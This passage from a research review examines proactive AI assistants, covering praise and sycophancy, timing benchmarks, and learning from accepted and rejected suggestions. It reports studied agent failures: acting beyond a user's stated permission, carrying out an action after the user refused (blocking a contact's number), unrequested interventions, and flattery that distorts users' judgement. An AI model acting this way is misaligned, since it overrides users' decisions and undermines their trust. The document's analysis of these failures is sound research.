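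This may be because the message was about the work rather than the person. Harari and Amir cite earlier research, which found that people respond less constructively to feedback when it draws attention to them rather than the task. By this reasoning, Helen would probably rather hear that the summary leaves out the delivery date than that she could be a clearer writer.

People were more patient with the agent when they felt they had a say in introducing it. One participant compared it to a puppy, not yet trustworthy but fun and full of potential. Another felt that someone had "thrust" it upon the team, and described it as "the person who speaks the most who is least invited". This participant and others thought an agent should earn its freedom to act by first doing small tasks well, as a new employee does. Some teams had already begun giving it low-stakes jobs within their own chat.

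Many of the complaints were about bad help, such as comments based on outdated documents or a vice-president being tagged in 16 bug reports, so it is unclear how much people would resent an agent that was always right. The researchers also chose participants to include both positive and negative opinions of the agent, so the interviews don't measure how common each reaction was.

### Praise before help

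Harari and Amir suggest that an assistant might cause less self-threat if it affirmed a user's competence before helping. They base this on research in which people became less defensive about a threat after something strengthened their positive view of themselves. They did not test the idea, but propose it for future research.

If the assistant first tells Helen that her slides make a strong case, she may be less likely to take its offer of a clearer summary as a sign that it thinks her work is poor. Such praise isn't necessarily sycophantic. If it is true, she learns which parts of her slides work and can leave them alone.

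An assistant that praises people whenever it is about to make a suggestion will give the most praise to those whose work deserves it least, because weak work usually needs more suggestions than strong work. Helen's colleague, whose slides need twelve corrections, would receive twelve compliments, while Helen would receive one.

Praise might also make people accept worse suggestions. The evidence on sycophancy shows that people can trust an assistant more because it takes their side. If praise made Helen more willing to accept a rewritten slide, a developer might count the accepted slide as a success even if it contained a mistake.

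Some people don't want praise from software. Several participants in Qadri and colleagues' study were uncomfortable with the agent's praise because they attributed it to language models' tendency to flatter. One said they never wanted the agent to "praise me" or be excited for them. Another said that a human assistant would keep the relationship professional and would not be "maintaining your self-esteem". Other participants liked the agent's friendliness and trusted the agent more because of it, so the same compliment might reassure one user and irritate another. Users might also learn to expect a correction after a compliment, and praise directed at the person could draw attention to their ability when they need to think about the task.

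An assistant could acknowledge the user's work without rating it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, partners began by describing what the writer appeared to be doing, such as moving from general principles to examples. One writer said this gave them confidence that the suggestion would be relevant. It also let writers check whether the partner had understood them, since a wrong description is easier to recognise than a wrong compliment. But a writer with a clear plan found the description unnecessary, and nobody has measured whether it reduces self-threat.

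An assistant could also reassure people with facts about others. Seven of the ten players in Li and colleagues' study felt better after seeing that others had struggled with the same puzzles, although one found the other players' solutions discouraging. An assistant could tell Helen that presenters often forget to include a delivery date, if that is true. It could also mention a cause unrelated to her ability, such as the client changing the date that morning.

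To find out whether praise helps, researchers could ask people to bring a piece of their own work, such as a presentation or a job application. An assistant would make the same kinds of suggestions to everyone but would introduce them in one of four ways:

- **No introduction.** The suggestion appears by itself.
- **Description.** The assistant says what the person seems to be trying to do.
- **Earned praise.** The assistant praises a particular strength that independent judges have confirmed.
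- **Automatic praise.** The assistant praises the work whatever its quality.

Some of the suggestions would improve the work, while others would sound plausible but make it worse. The researchers would measure self-threat and record which suggestions people accepted. Suppose people accept 60% of the good suggestions and 20% of the bad ones when no praise introduces them. If earned praise raises acceptance of good suggestions to 70% and leaves acceptance of bad ones unchanged, it has probably made people less defensive. If automatic praise raises acceptance to 70% for good suggestions and 30% for bad ones, it has only made people more compliant.

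Participants should also estimate the quality of their work before and after, so the researchers can compare these estimates with the judges' ratings. If automatic praise led people with weak work to overrate it, that would harm them even if they felt less threatened. The experiment should last several weeks, because people may enjoy the compliments at first but tire of them over time.

It would also need far more people than the studies of writers and players, which had between 10 and 21 users. Researchers would need about 270 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the increase in self-threat that Harari and Amir found for ChatGPT. If praise removed only half of that increase, they would need about 1,100 per group.

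## How the failures are measured and how current models score

An assistant can do well on one measure and badly on another, because every measure misses some kinds of failure. Research on proactive assistants mostly uses the six measures in this table.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement rate | Whether people open or take up suggestions in everyday use | Missed needs, and whether the suggestion did any good |
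| Task performance | The speed or quality of finished work | Annoyance, loss of control, and tasks without a clear right answer |
| Preference | Which of two assistants people would rather use | The reason for the choice, and harm that people haven't noticed |
| Intrusiveness rating | How disruptive the help felt | Whether the help was worth the disruption |
| Simulated users | Reactions to a large number of interventions at little expense | Tiredness, embarrassment and broken concentration |
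| Human verdicts | Whether a particular intervention or silence was right, and what was wrong with it | The effect on the person who would have received it |

### Measures that disagree

A company can calculate an engagement rate from its logs, but it first has to decide what counts as accepting a suggestion. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined 395 cases in which a chatbot proposed how it would proceed with a conversation. Users explicitly accepted 7% of these proposals, accepted 2% within limits, accepted 41% only implicitly, and ignored 24%. The acceptance rate could therefore be 7% or 51%, depending on the definition.

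Ignored suggestions can also be useful. If Helen reads a banner about the airport coach and books a seat on her laptop, the assistant may record that she ignored the banner. The writers who ignored more than half of their "partners'" interventions still rated the help highly.

Task performance and user preference can also conflict. Student programmers generally passed more tests with a persistent assistant than with ordinary chat, but only about half preferred it. Preference is an unreliable measure of performance, since people rated sycophantic replies more highly even though they distorted people's judgement.

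An assistant's intrusiveness may not show up in ratings of its general quality. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), 32 people used two robot systems and rated them about equally intelligent (3.71 and 3.64), but rated the first more intrusive (2.88 and 1.91). Combining several ratings can hide the same problem. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes a scale that covers timing, intrusiveness, usefulness, relevance and respect for the user's control. If five such ratings were simply averaged, an assistant with the worst possible mark for intrusiveness and top marks for everything else would still get 4.2 out of 5.

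Ratings also depend on people's experience with proactive assistants. None of the 20 people who rated ProAgent, the assistant for augmented-reality glasses, called its help intrusive, but Yang and colleagues report that 90% of them had never used a proactive assistant before, so they had had little chance to tire of one.

Researchers can have a language model play the user instead of recruiting people. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini play a phone user in 143 scenarios. This simulated user could accept a proposal, reject it, or ignore it and look for more information first. It accepted 63.7% of the proposals from Qwen 3 4B, a small model, but only 18.5% of that model's attempts at the scenarios succeeded. The user accepts a proposal before the assistant carries it out, so a high acceptance rate shows only that the proposals sounded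 useful. The user accepted 78.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proposals, and 42.0% of that model's attempts succeeded.

Simulated users also differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same set of tasks. The simulated users made the agents look more successful and gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. Automatic scores based on fixed rules were unrelated to the quality people perceived.

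*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Both studies concerned agents that respond to requests. The gap may be wider for proactive assistants, because interruptions don't break a simulated user's concentration. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user leaves out fatigue, emotions and multitasking, but they found that assistants kept the same ranking when other models played the user. Simulated users are therefore probably better for comparing assistants than for predicting how many suggestions real people will accept.

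### HALO

HALO, a benchmark from October 2026, uses human verdicts instead. Pei and colleagues invented 50 people, five for each of ten areas of life such as health, travel and work, and gave each person eight scenarios. The need in each scenario was a missing prerequisite for a later activity, a stalled activity, a risk, or an optional opportunity. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the 400 scenarios, and human reviewers sent 111 back for revision.

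Each scenario has four to six events, such as an incoming email or a change to the calendar. The test stops after one of these events and prompts a model to choose what to do. The model can search the person's apps, databases and files any number of times, then takes one action or none. Ten models responded at two moments in every scenario, for a total of 8,000 responses.

The responses fall into four levels:

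- **Level 0, observation.** The model may search for information, but doesn't intervene.
- **Level 1, attention.** It tells the user about something, as in a reminder.
- **Level 2, preparation.** It prepares something for later, such as a draft email.
- **Level 3, execution.** It changes the user's commitments or affects the outside world, for instance by sending the email or paying a bill.

A higher level isn't necessarily better. The models chose level 1 in 69% of cases, level 3 in 16%, level 0 in 11% and level 2 in 4%.

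Twenty annotators then judged the responses. They accepted an intervention if the evidence supported it and it was useful, well timed and suitable in scope, and they accepted silence if the model was right not to intervene. When they rejected an intervention, they recorded whether it came too early or too late, whether it did too little or too much, and whether it had another fault, such as irrelevance. The table shows the main results as percentages of each model's 800 responses.

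| Model | Acceptable | Silent | Wrongly silent | Too early | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9 | 30.1 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 31.8 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 21.4 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.6 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 24.3 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 19.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 55.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 19.8 |
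| GLM 5.3 Flash | 54.1 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 23.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 26.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 41.5 | 20.6 | 9.6 | 22.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 30.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 27.8 | 17.3 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest acceptability, with annotators accepting 72.88% of its decisions. Its 3.13-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is uncertain because the models didn't all respond at the same moments, and adjusting for this changed the gap between some pairs of models by up to 3.27 points. The adjustment didn't change the ranking, however.

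The most common problem was over-proactivity, meaning responses that came too early, went too far, or both. Annotators found it in 2,188 of the 3,575 responses they rejected (61.20%), which is about 27% of all responses. They flagged unsupported or irrelevant content in 794 responses, about 22% of the rejected ones and 10% of the total. A single response could have both faults.

The scenario design contributed to this result. Every scenario had to include a moment when intervening would be too early and another when it would be too late, so a model that always intervened was bound to make timing mistakes. The models were too early about three times as often as too late, but that ratio depends partly on how many moments of each kind the test contained.

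Assistants that went too far often exceeded the user's permission. In one scenario, a stored note allowed the assistant to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8 27B sent only those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive.

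Annotators rejected some interventions even when they were well timed. Among these, 53% of the reminders gave too little help, while 76% of the executed actions went too far. For three-quarters of those excessive actions, another model had offered more modest help at the same moment, by sending a reminder or preparing something, and the annotator had accepted it.

### When more interventions help

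Intervening more often improves a model's acceptability only if it should have intervened in enough of the cases where it stayed silent. Pei and colleagues compared two pairs of models at moments when both models in a pair had responded. The table converts their percentages into numbers of responses.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B compared with Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
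| Shared moments | 623 | 201 |
| Interventions | 180 more | 55 more |
| Responses that came too early or went too far | 134 more | 12 more |
| Acceptable responses | 92 fewer | 29 more |

Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 180 more times than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but annotators accepted only 37 more of its interventions. They also approved 129 fewer of its silences, so it had 92 fewer acceptable responses overall.

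Across the whole test, annotators approved about 76% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's silences but only 53% of Qwen 3.5 9B's, so the smaller Qwen model had more silences worth replacing with help. The larger Qwen model also gave fuller help. It was wrongly silent or did too little in 36 fewer cases than the smaller one, which far outweighed its 12 extra cases of over-proactivity.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of intervening more often. The two Qwen models differ in size as well as version, and Gemini 3.8 Flash searched for information more than twice as many times per response as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash usually searched carefully before staying silent, running an average of 17 commands before the silences that annotators approved and 15 before the interventions they accepted. A cleaner experiment would use one model and vary only how confident it must be before intervening.

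### Reading before reminding

Annotators accepted 59.0% of HALO's reminders when the model had read something in the user's databases or files, and 40.8% when it hadn't. They judged 5.2% of the first group insufficient and 15.5% of the second. Reading might help because the model can then include details it has found, such as a repair company's number, instead of only suggesting that the user call for a repair.

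The 18-point difference is only an association, because nobody assigned models at random to read or not to read. Better models may read more and also, for other reasons, write better reminders. Some moments may also make it obvious which file to open and what to tell the user. When Pei and colleagues compared reminders at the same moment and adjusted for the model, the difference fell to 9.25 points.

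Even that smaller difference may not be due only to reading the files. A model might open a file because it has already understood the situation, and that understanding could explain the better reminder. Researchers could test this by giving the same model access to the files in a random half of its trials and comparing the reminders.

### What HALO leaves out

Only one annotator judged each response, so HALO doesn't show how often a second annotator would have agreed. The same annotator judged every model's responses to a given scenario, which makes comparisons between models fairer. But the annotators had broadly similar backgrounds, and people with other tastes might accept more or fewer reminders.

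The verdicts have also proved hard to predict. Pei and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B on 7,600 of the judged responses, which raised its accuracy on the other 400 from 48.5% to 56.0%. However, approving every response would have been right about 55% of the time across the whole collection. Either the training was inadequate or the verdicts depended heavily on the individual annotator.

The scenarios were built around needs, so they can't show how often needs arise in daily life or how many false alarms a model would raise on days when the user doesn't need help.

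HALO also doesn't measure how annoyance builds up. The test resets the environment before every response and the user never reacts, so annotators judge each reminder without considering how many came before it. A model could score well with 20 reminders that are each reasonable, even though no one would want them all on the same day.

### Timing in real conversations

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected timing judgments from the people who took part in the conversations, whereas HALO's annotators judged on behalf of invented people. In groups of two to four, 89 participants held 35 typed conversations about research topics or plans for a trip or event. Afterwards, they wrote 384 factual messages that an assistant could have contributed, such as a list of cheaper restaurants. Group members marked the best point in the conversation for each message and the range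 in which it would have been acceptable, or said that it should not appear at all.

Participants often disagreed about the best point in the conversation for a message, choosing the same one for only 30% of messages. But for 77% of messages, there was at least one point that everyone found acceptable. A message can fit in more than one place. For example, participants put one suggestion about snacks both where food first came up and where the group returned to the subject much later.

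Fifteen language models then decided when to send the same messages. When they could read the whole conversation first, 92.7% of their choices fell within at least one participant's acceptable range. That share dropped to 50.5% when they had to decide turn by turn, without seeing what came next. In the turn-by-turn test, 46.4% of the messages came too early for every participant and 1.0% came too late for every participant.

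The live test makes early messages likely because a model could speak too soon at any turn and can't take a message back. If the right moment is the 26th turn and a model has a 5% chance of wrongly speaking at each turn before it, the model will speak too early 72% of the time. People from outside the group who did the live task also spoke too early in 39.7% of cases, which means much of the difficulty comes from not knowing where a conversation will go.

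The models' reasoning suggests a more specific weakness, though. In 92.8% of cases, the only reason they gave for speaking was that the message was relevant to the current turn. They explicitly considered waiting in 0.14% of cases. Relevance is a poor guide to whether a later moment would suit the group better.

Wang and colleagues asked participants for their preferences after the conversation. This avoids interrupting them, but it can't test whether a message would have improved the discussion or changed its direction. Each judgement also covered only one message, so the test, like HALO, doesn't measure how people would react to several.

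### KnowU-Bench

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant that asks permission respects the answer, using an emulated Android phone. In 64 tasks, the agent receives no specific request. It sees the time, the place, the phone's screen and a log of the user's past activity, and must decide whether to act, ask first or stay silent. GPT-4o plays the user, who may be a researcher, a developer, a student or a grandmother, and answers when the agent asks for permission.

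KnowU-Bench distinguishes three mistakes in deciding whether to intervene:

- **False passivity.** The grandmother usually checks the Beijing weather in her browser in the morning. At 8:10 the agent did nothing.
- **Unwarranted intervention.** Nothing in the user's situation called for help, but the agent opened a shopping app and began browsing without asking.
- **Acting after a refusal.** The developer received a text from someone called Bob with a new phone number. The agent asked whether it should do anything, and the user said no. It then marked Bob's message as spam and blocked the number.

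False passivity means the agent missed a need, but this example also shows a weakness in the test. The agent was supposed to follow the habit in the grandmother's profile, but nobody asked a real person whether she would want her phone to open the weather page, and she may enjoy opening it herself.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate across the whole benchmark. Chen, Lu and colleagues classified its failures on the proactive tasks and found that 60% were unwarranted interventions, 20% were false passivity and 5% were actions after a refusal. In the remaining 15%, it made the right decision but failed to navigate the phone's menus. This fits HALO's finding that models over-intervene more often than they under-intervene. However, the model's success rates imply that it failed only about 20 of the 64 tasks, so the 60% is about 12 cases and the 5% is one.

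Models with similar overall success rates can behave very differently. Qwen 3.5 397B completed 62.5% of the proactive tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 69%. Qwen stayed silent in 73.7% of the cases that called for silence and stopped after 75.0% of refusals, but it acted in only 31.8% of the cases where it should have, compared with 70.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That difference would matter to someone who wanted an assistant to take care of routine chores.

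### Proactivity-Gym and the depth of help

Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym, a test environment that examines how much an assistant does on its own over several simulated days. Each of its ten scenarios, such as planning a trip or buying a monitor, has three versions of the user. One wants to approve every change, another lets the assistant prepare things, and the third fully delegates specified actions. An assistant that does the same work for all three can therefore do too much for one and too little for another, even if the work is correct.

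In the accompanying study, 30 people compared pairs of assistants whose work was equally good. One assistant kept to the depth of help the user had requested. The other either acted when it should have asked or asked when it should have acted. Participants chose the assistant that respected the request in 88.3% of comparisons. The figure was 85.7% when the request matched what they personally wanted and 90.6% when it didn't, so they seem to have judged the assistants by the user's wishes rather than their own.

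People's choices changed when the assistant that respected the user's request did incomplete work and the one that ignored it did the job perfectly. When the user had asked to approve changes first, people still chose the assistant that waited for approval 68.3% of the time. When the user had delegated the job, they chose the assistant that acted without asking only 15.0% of the time. People therefore seem to mind an unauthorised action more than an unnecessary question.

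The participants were students and professionals who already knew language models well, and they read about the assistants instead of using them. The users in the scenarios had explicitly stated how much help they wanted. The 88.3% therefore shows that people value an assistant that follows such an instruction, but it doesn't measure what they prefer when they haven't given one.

Models often got the depth wrong. Claude Opus 5 did best, matching the user's preference in 52.4% of tasks on average, while the other models averaged between 39% and 51%. In many of the mistakes, unlike in HALO, the model did too little. When a user had delegated a task, models ended it without a valid attempt to carry it out in 77.21% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45.96%.

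This doesn't necessarily contradict HALO. Oh and colleagues tested only two of HALO's ten models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.5 9B, and turned off the models' extended reasoning in their main runs. In some cases, the model may also have made no attempt because it didn't notice the need. The two results suggest that a model can overstep in one setting and hold back in another, so a general instruction to be more or less proactive may fix one fault while worsening the other.

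Models also rarely told the user that a less urgent task could wait. Each scenario in Proactivity-Gym includes a point at which two tasks compete for limited time or resources, and the assistant has to attend to the urgent one and say that the other can wait. Claude Opus 5 did both in 51.7% of runs, and every other model averaged below 20%. Overall, models chose the urgent task in 44% of runs but explicitly postponed the other in only 11%. Some of these failures may have been harmless, because an assistant that dealt with the urgent task but didn't mention the other got no credit.

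Two language models also rated how much a user would trust each assistant, from 1 to 5. They gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.72 for being understandable and 4.60 for competence, even though it chose the wrong depth of help in almost half its tasks. Across all runs, their trust ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the quality of the work, but only 0.23 with whether the assistant respected the user's preferred depth.

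The human participants reacted much more strongly to such lapses, and their trust fell sharply even though the assistant's work was correct. They read shorter logs written to make the lapse clear, so their ratings aren't directly comparable with the language models'. Even so, a developer who relied on the language models' ratings could easily release an assistant that does good work but keeps ignoring how much help users asked for.

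## Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

People want different amounts of help, so an assistant has to learn what each user prefers. Explicit settings are the clearest source of this information. If Helen tells her assistant never to message her during meetings, it can obey from the first day. But she has to foresee the problem, and she probably wouldn't think to ban prescription reminders until one had appeared in front of her clients.

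Accept and dismiss buttons require less foresight, because Helen only has to react to the suggestions she sees. The assistant can infer unstated preferences from many such reactions. For instance, if she reads travel messages in the evening but swipes them away in the morning, she probably prefers to get them in the evening.

A new user has no such history, so developers also use other people's judgements to train a reward model, which predicts whether a person would approve of a suggestion. They then use its predictions to train or check the assistant. Sensors can also detect signs of strain, such as sweating, without any effort from the user, though these signs don't show what would help.

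### The reward model behind ProactiveBench

Much of this work builds on *Proactive Agent*, the 2024 paper in which Lu and colleagues introduced ProactiveBench. Nine language models proposed tasks for a user at particular moments, and three annotators judged a selection of the proposals. The annotators could accept a proposal, reject it, or decide that the moment called for no help, so they could approve of silence as well as suggestions.

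Lu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 1,640 of these judged cases and tested it on another 120. Its verdicts matched the annotators' with an F1 score of 91.80%. F1 combines precision (the share of its approvals that were right) with recall (the share of cases deserving approval that received it). In the test cases where the user needed nothing, GPT-4o without this training approved every suggestion, while the trained Llama model rejected every one.

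The paper's other headline figure, an F1 of 66.47%, measures the assistant rather than the reward model. The assistant, a version of Qwen2 7B trained on 6,790 synthetic events, had a recall of 100%, but the reward model accepted only 49.78% of its suggestions. These two numbers give

2 × 0.4978 × 1 / (0.4978 + 1) = 0.6647

An assistant can therefore score 66% when half of its suggestions are unwanted. Training raised the score by less than six points, from 60.74%, and GPT-4o scored 64.60% without that training.

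Lu and colleagues also had the reward model give feedback on draft suggestions before the user saw them. GPT-4o mini's false-alarm rate fell from 64.7% to 36.5%, but its recall fell from 100% to 55.5%, because models tended to stop making suggestions after negative feedback. Allowing up to three suggestions at once reduced false alarms about as much and kept recall at 99%. However, the test counted a set as a success if the reward model accepted any suggestion in it, and a real user would have to read them all.

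### Training on what real people do

PRISM later cut unwanted interventions on the same benchmark to 22.9%, mostly by making better suggestions. For ProAgentBench, Tang and colleagues replaced the synthetic events with recordings of real computer use. They trained Llama 3.1 8B once on 741 real examples and once on 741 synthetic ones. Without this training, the model correctly judged whether someone needed help in 57.3% of cases. Synthetic data raised this to 62.1% and real data to 74.0%. But the recordings only show when people turned to a language model, so the trained model learned to predict requests.

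Companies can learn from live reactions instead. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trained the completion model that makes fewer suggestions than its predecessor. In a simplified version of their method, the model earns 0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and gets 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for a suggestion is

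0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Speaking therefore raises the expected reward only when p is above 25%. This is the threshold rule for deciding whether to speak, but the model learns it from rewards and doesn't have to output a probability. During training the model varies its behaviour at random, and each update makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely. Each update must be calculated from suggestions made by the current version, so Cursor has to release a new version to users and collect their reactions before every update, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

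GitHub first trained the model behind Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict a programmer's next change, on finished changes that programmers had submitted for review. That model rarely changed unfinished code and often suggested nothing. GitHub then trained on recordings of volunteers editing code, and later had a large reasoning model grade the suggestions during training. GitHub chose which version to release partly based on which suggestions programmers accepted.

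The figures for 2025 show how each release compared with the version it replaced.

| Change in | April | May | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | +17.9% | −18.8% | −24.5% |
| Acceptance rate | +10.0% | +23.2% | +26.5% |
| Rate of hiding suggestions | −17.5% | −20.0% | −25.6% |

In April every measure of approval improved, but developers complained that there were too many suggestions, so GitHub had to reduce the number in May. In November the number shown fell by another 24.5%, while the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%. If these are relative changes, programmers accepted about 4.5% fewer suggestions in total (0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.955), which may be a fair exchange for a quarter fewer interruptions.

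### Why acceptance can mislead

Lu and colleagues aimed to maximise the rate at which users accept suggestions, and valued every acceptance equally. Suppose Helen's assistant can send her one card about her café each morning. She likes interviews with successful café owners and opens those cards 80% of the time. She would not welcome a warning that her budget leaves out a £10,000 repair, and would act on it only 20% of the time. Suppose also that the interview is worth 1 unit to her and the warning 50, and that dismissing either card wastes 1 unit.

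| Card | Chance of acceptance | Average value to Helen | Average reward under the 25% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 80% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Warning | 20% | 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 | 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 |

The warning is worth about 15 times as much to Helen as the interview, but an assistant trained on acceptance would send the interview. If it had only the warning to offer, it would say nothing, because silence earns 0 and it would expect the warning to earn less. With these values, the warning would be worth sending even if Helen had only a 2% chance of acting on it. Users' preference for sycophantic replies makes such a gap between what they accept and what helps them more likely.

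The danger is smaller for code completion, where one accepted edit is worth roughly as much as another of the same length. Cursor's full reward also accounts for a suggestion's size. But in their work on Copilot, Mozannar and colleagues found that using acceptance to choose which suggestions to display could lower the suggestions' quality. A developer could weight each acceptance by its value, but can't tell that value from the click. For the café, a better sign would be whether Helen later changed her budget.

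### Dismissals and silence

A dismissal contains even less information than an acceptance. Suppose Helen swipes away a message about the airport coach. Her brother may be driving her, she may be in a meeting and prefer to see the message an hour later, or she may already have booked a seat. The assistant should drop the subject in the first case, wait in the second, and check her bookings in the third. If it records only that she dismissed a travel message, it may send fewer of them and fail to tell her that her flight is leaving early.

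Developers often resolve this ambiguity by setting a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code completion system that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes some other edit. A programmer who spends more than ten seconds reading a long suggestion would therefore be recorded as rejecting it. *WildReward* (2026) describes a more cautious method for ordinary chats, which infers approval from the user's next message and has a separate category for unclear reactions such as "Okay, next question". But its instructions also let the language model reclassify an unclear reaction according to the quality of the answer, in which case the label reflects the model's assessment rather than the user's.

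An assistant could ask for the reason with buttons marked "not relevant", "not now" and "already done". This would distinguish between the three explanations for Helen's swipe, but it would also make another small demand on her attention.

Helen can't react to a suggestion she never sees, so an assistant that doesn't mention the coach gets no feedback on whether she wanted it. If the assistant stops raising a subject after a few dismissals, it collects no new evidence and may stay silent even after she becomes interested again.

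One solution is to make some suggestions that the assistant would normally withhold, as Cursor's training does through random variation. This does little harm in code completion, where a useless suggestion disappears at the next keystroke, but experimental banners during Helen's presentation would be more disruptive. Developers can also observe what people do without help. The editing sessions that GitHub recorded and the computer use in ProAgentBench include moments when a suggestion might have been useful but nobody made one.

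### A thousand simulated people

Simulated users can explain their reactions, which real users seldom do. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play 1,000 people whose backgrounds matched US census statistics, each with a schedule for a week. An assistant offered help at various points, and the simulated person said whether it was appropriate, why, and how they would have preferred it. The reasons fell into five categories: timing, which subjects mattered most, how much the assistant should do alone, communication style, and adaptation to the setting.

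Xuan and colleagues used about 100,000 such reactions to train a model small enough to run on a phone. The assistant then adapts to its owner without further training. When the owner rejects, ignores or gives a low rating to a suggestion, the software compares the model's internal activity for the unwanted response with that for the owner's description of a better one. It stores the difference as a direction for the relevant category and adds it to the model's activity in later responses. The adjustment grows stronger with repeated complaints and fades if nothing supports it.

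In simulation, the trained model's decisions about when to speak matched users' wishes 82% of the time, compared with 14% for the untrained model. Most of the benefit came from the first 100 people, and increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 did not further improve timing. On types of activity left out of training, adapting to individuals produced no statistically significant gain over the general training.

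The results also depended heavily on which model played the user. The average timing score was 0.875 with GPT-4.1, 0.546 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.404 with Llama 3.1 70B. Nathani and colleagues found a similar dependence in their phone scenarios. As the simulated user, GPT-5 mini accepted 79.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proposals, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 49.5%. A system trained on a simulated user's responses may therefore learn the preferences of one language model. The system in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), for example, receives +1 when a simulated user finally accepts and −1 when the user rejects.

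Real users only partly confirmed the gain. Thirty-four people compared pairs of responses to illustrated everyday situations and preferred the personalised one 62% of the time. The assistant had apparently personalised those responses to simulated people, so the comparison tested its general training more than how well it adapted to the participants.

The same people then went through ten situations with an assistant that stayed the same, adapted to their feedback, or alternated between the two. Those with the adaptive version gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction. But each group had only about 11 people, and Xuan and colleagues treat the differences as descriptive. Nobody in the study used the assistant in daily life. *ProactBench* similarly states that teaching a model when people welcome initiative would require preference data from real sessions.

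### Support during a survey

An assistant can learn from the times it doesn't offer help if it finds out how the user did without it. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 people who answered general-knowledge questions on a computer. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, while software tracked hesitation and changes of direction in the mouse movements. The system estimated mental strain from these signals and the known difficulty of each question, and a pop-up offered help if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Participants who accepted could select any part of the question for a language model to explain.

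The threshold started at 12 and changed after every question. A higher threshold meant fewer offers.

| What happened | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | +1 | −4 |
| Offer accepted | −1 | −2 |
| Offer refused | +4 | +2 |

If someone refused help and then answered correctly, the threshold rose to 16, making the system less likely to offer help. A single wrong answer given without an offer of help lowered it again. To test the rule, Liu and colleagues also gave every participant a block of 20 questions with random changes to the threshold and another with the rule reversed.

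| | Normal rule | Random changes | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| Offers per block | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Offers accepted per block | 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Participants also found the system with the normal rule more dependable and reported less effort. The paper's headline improvement of 21% is measured against an initial block without help, where the figure was 41%, so it includes the effect of getting any help at all. The seven-point lead over random changes is a fairer comparison.

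Liu and colleagues attribute that lead to better timing. Participants also accepted three more explanations per block under the normal rule than with random changes, and answered only 1.4 more questions correctly, so the lead could instead come from the extra help. An experiment with equal numbers of offers could separate the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of help. No block used a fixed threshold or a simple help button, so it is also unclear whether the sensors helped enough to justify using them.

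The rule depends on knowing the right answers, and Helen's assistant would rarely know them. The rule also lowers the threshold after every acceptance, even if the person didn't need the help. One participant said that even at 100% certainty "it cost me nothing to be more sure". Someone who accepts every offer just to be reassured would gradually train the system to interrupt at every question. Several participants began to wait for help and became frustrated when it didn't come.

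### Remedies and the evidence for them

Developers and researchers have proposed several ways to make proactive assistants less annoying. The table separates the methods they have tested from those they have only recommended.

| Remedy | Closest test | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Rush Hour players who set their own timer rated automatic help at least as highly as players with a button rated requested help | Whether opting in makes an everyday assistant less annoying |
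| Adjustable frequency | Completion tools that made fewer or later suggestions had higher acceptance rates | Whether users choose a good frequency for themselves |
| Quiet display | Writers ignored 58% of fading tags and still rated the help highly | The same suggestions in quiet and prominent form |
| Remembering refusals | The survey system's normal rule did better than random or reversed changes | Memory of refusals alone, over weeks of daily use |
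| Initiative that grows with reliability | None | The whole idea |

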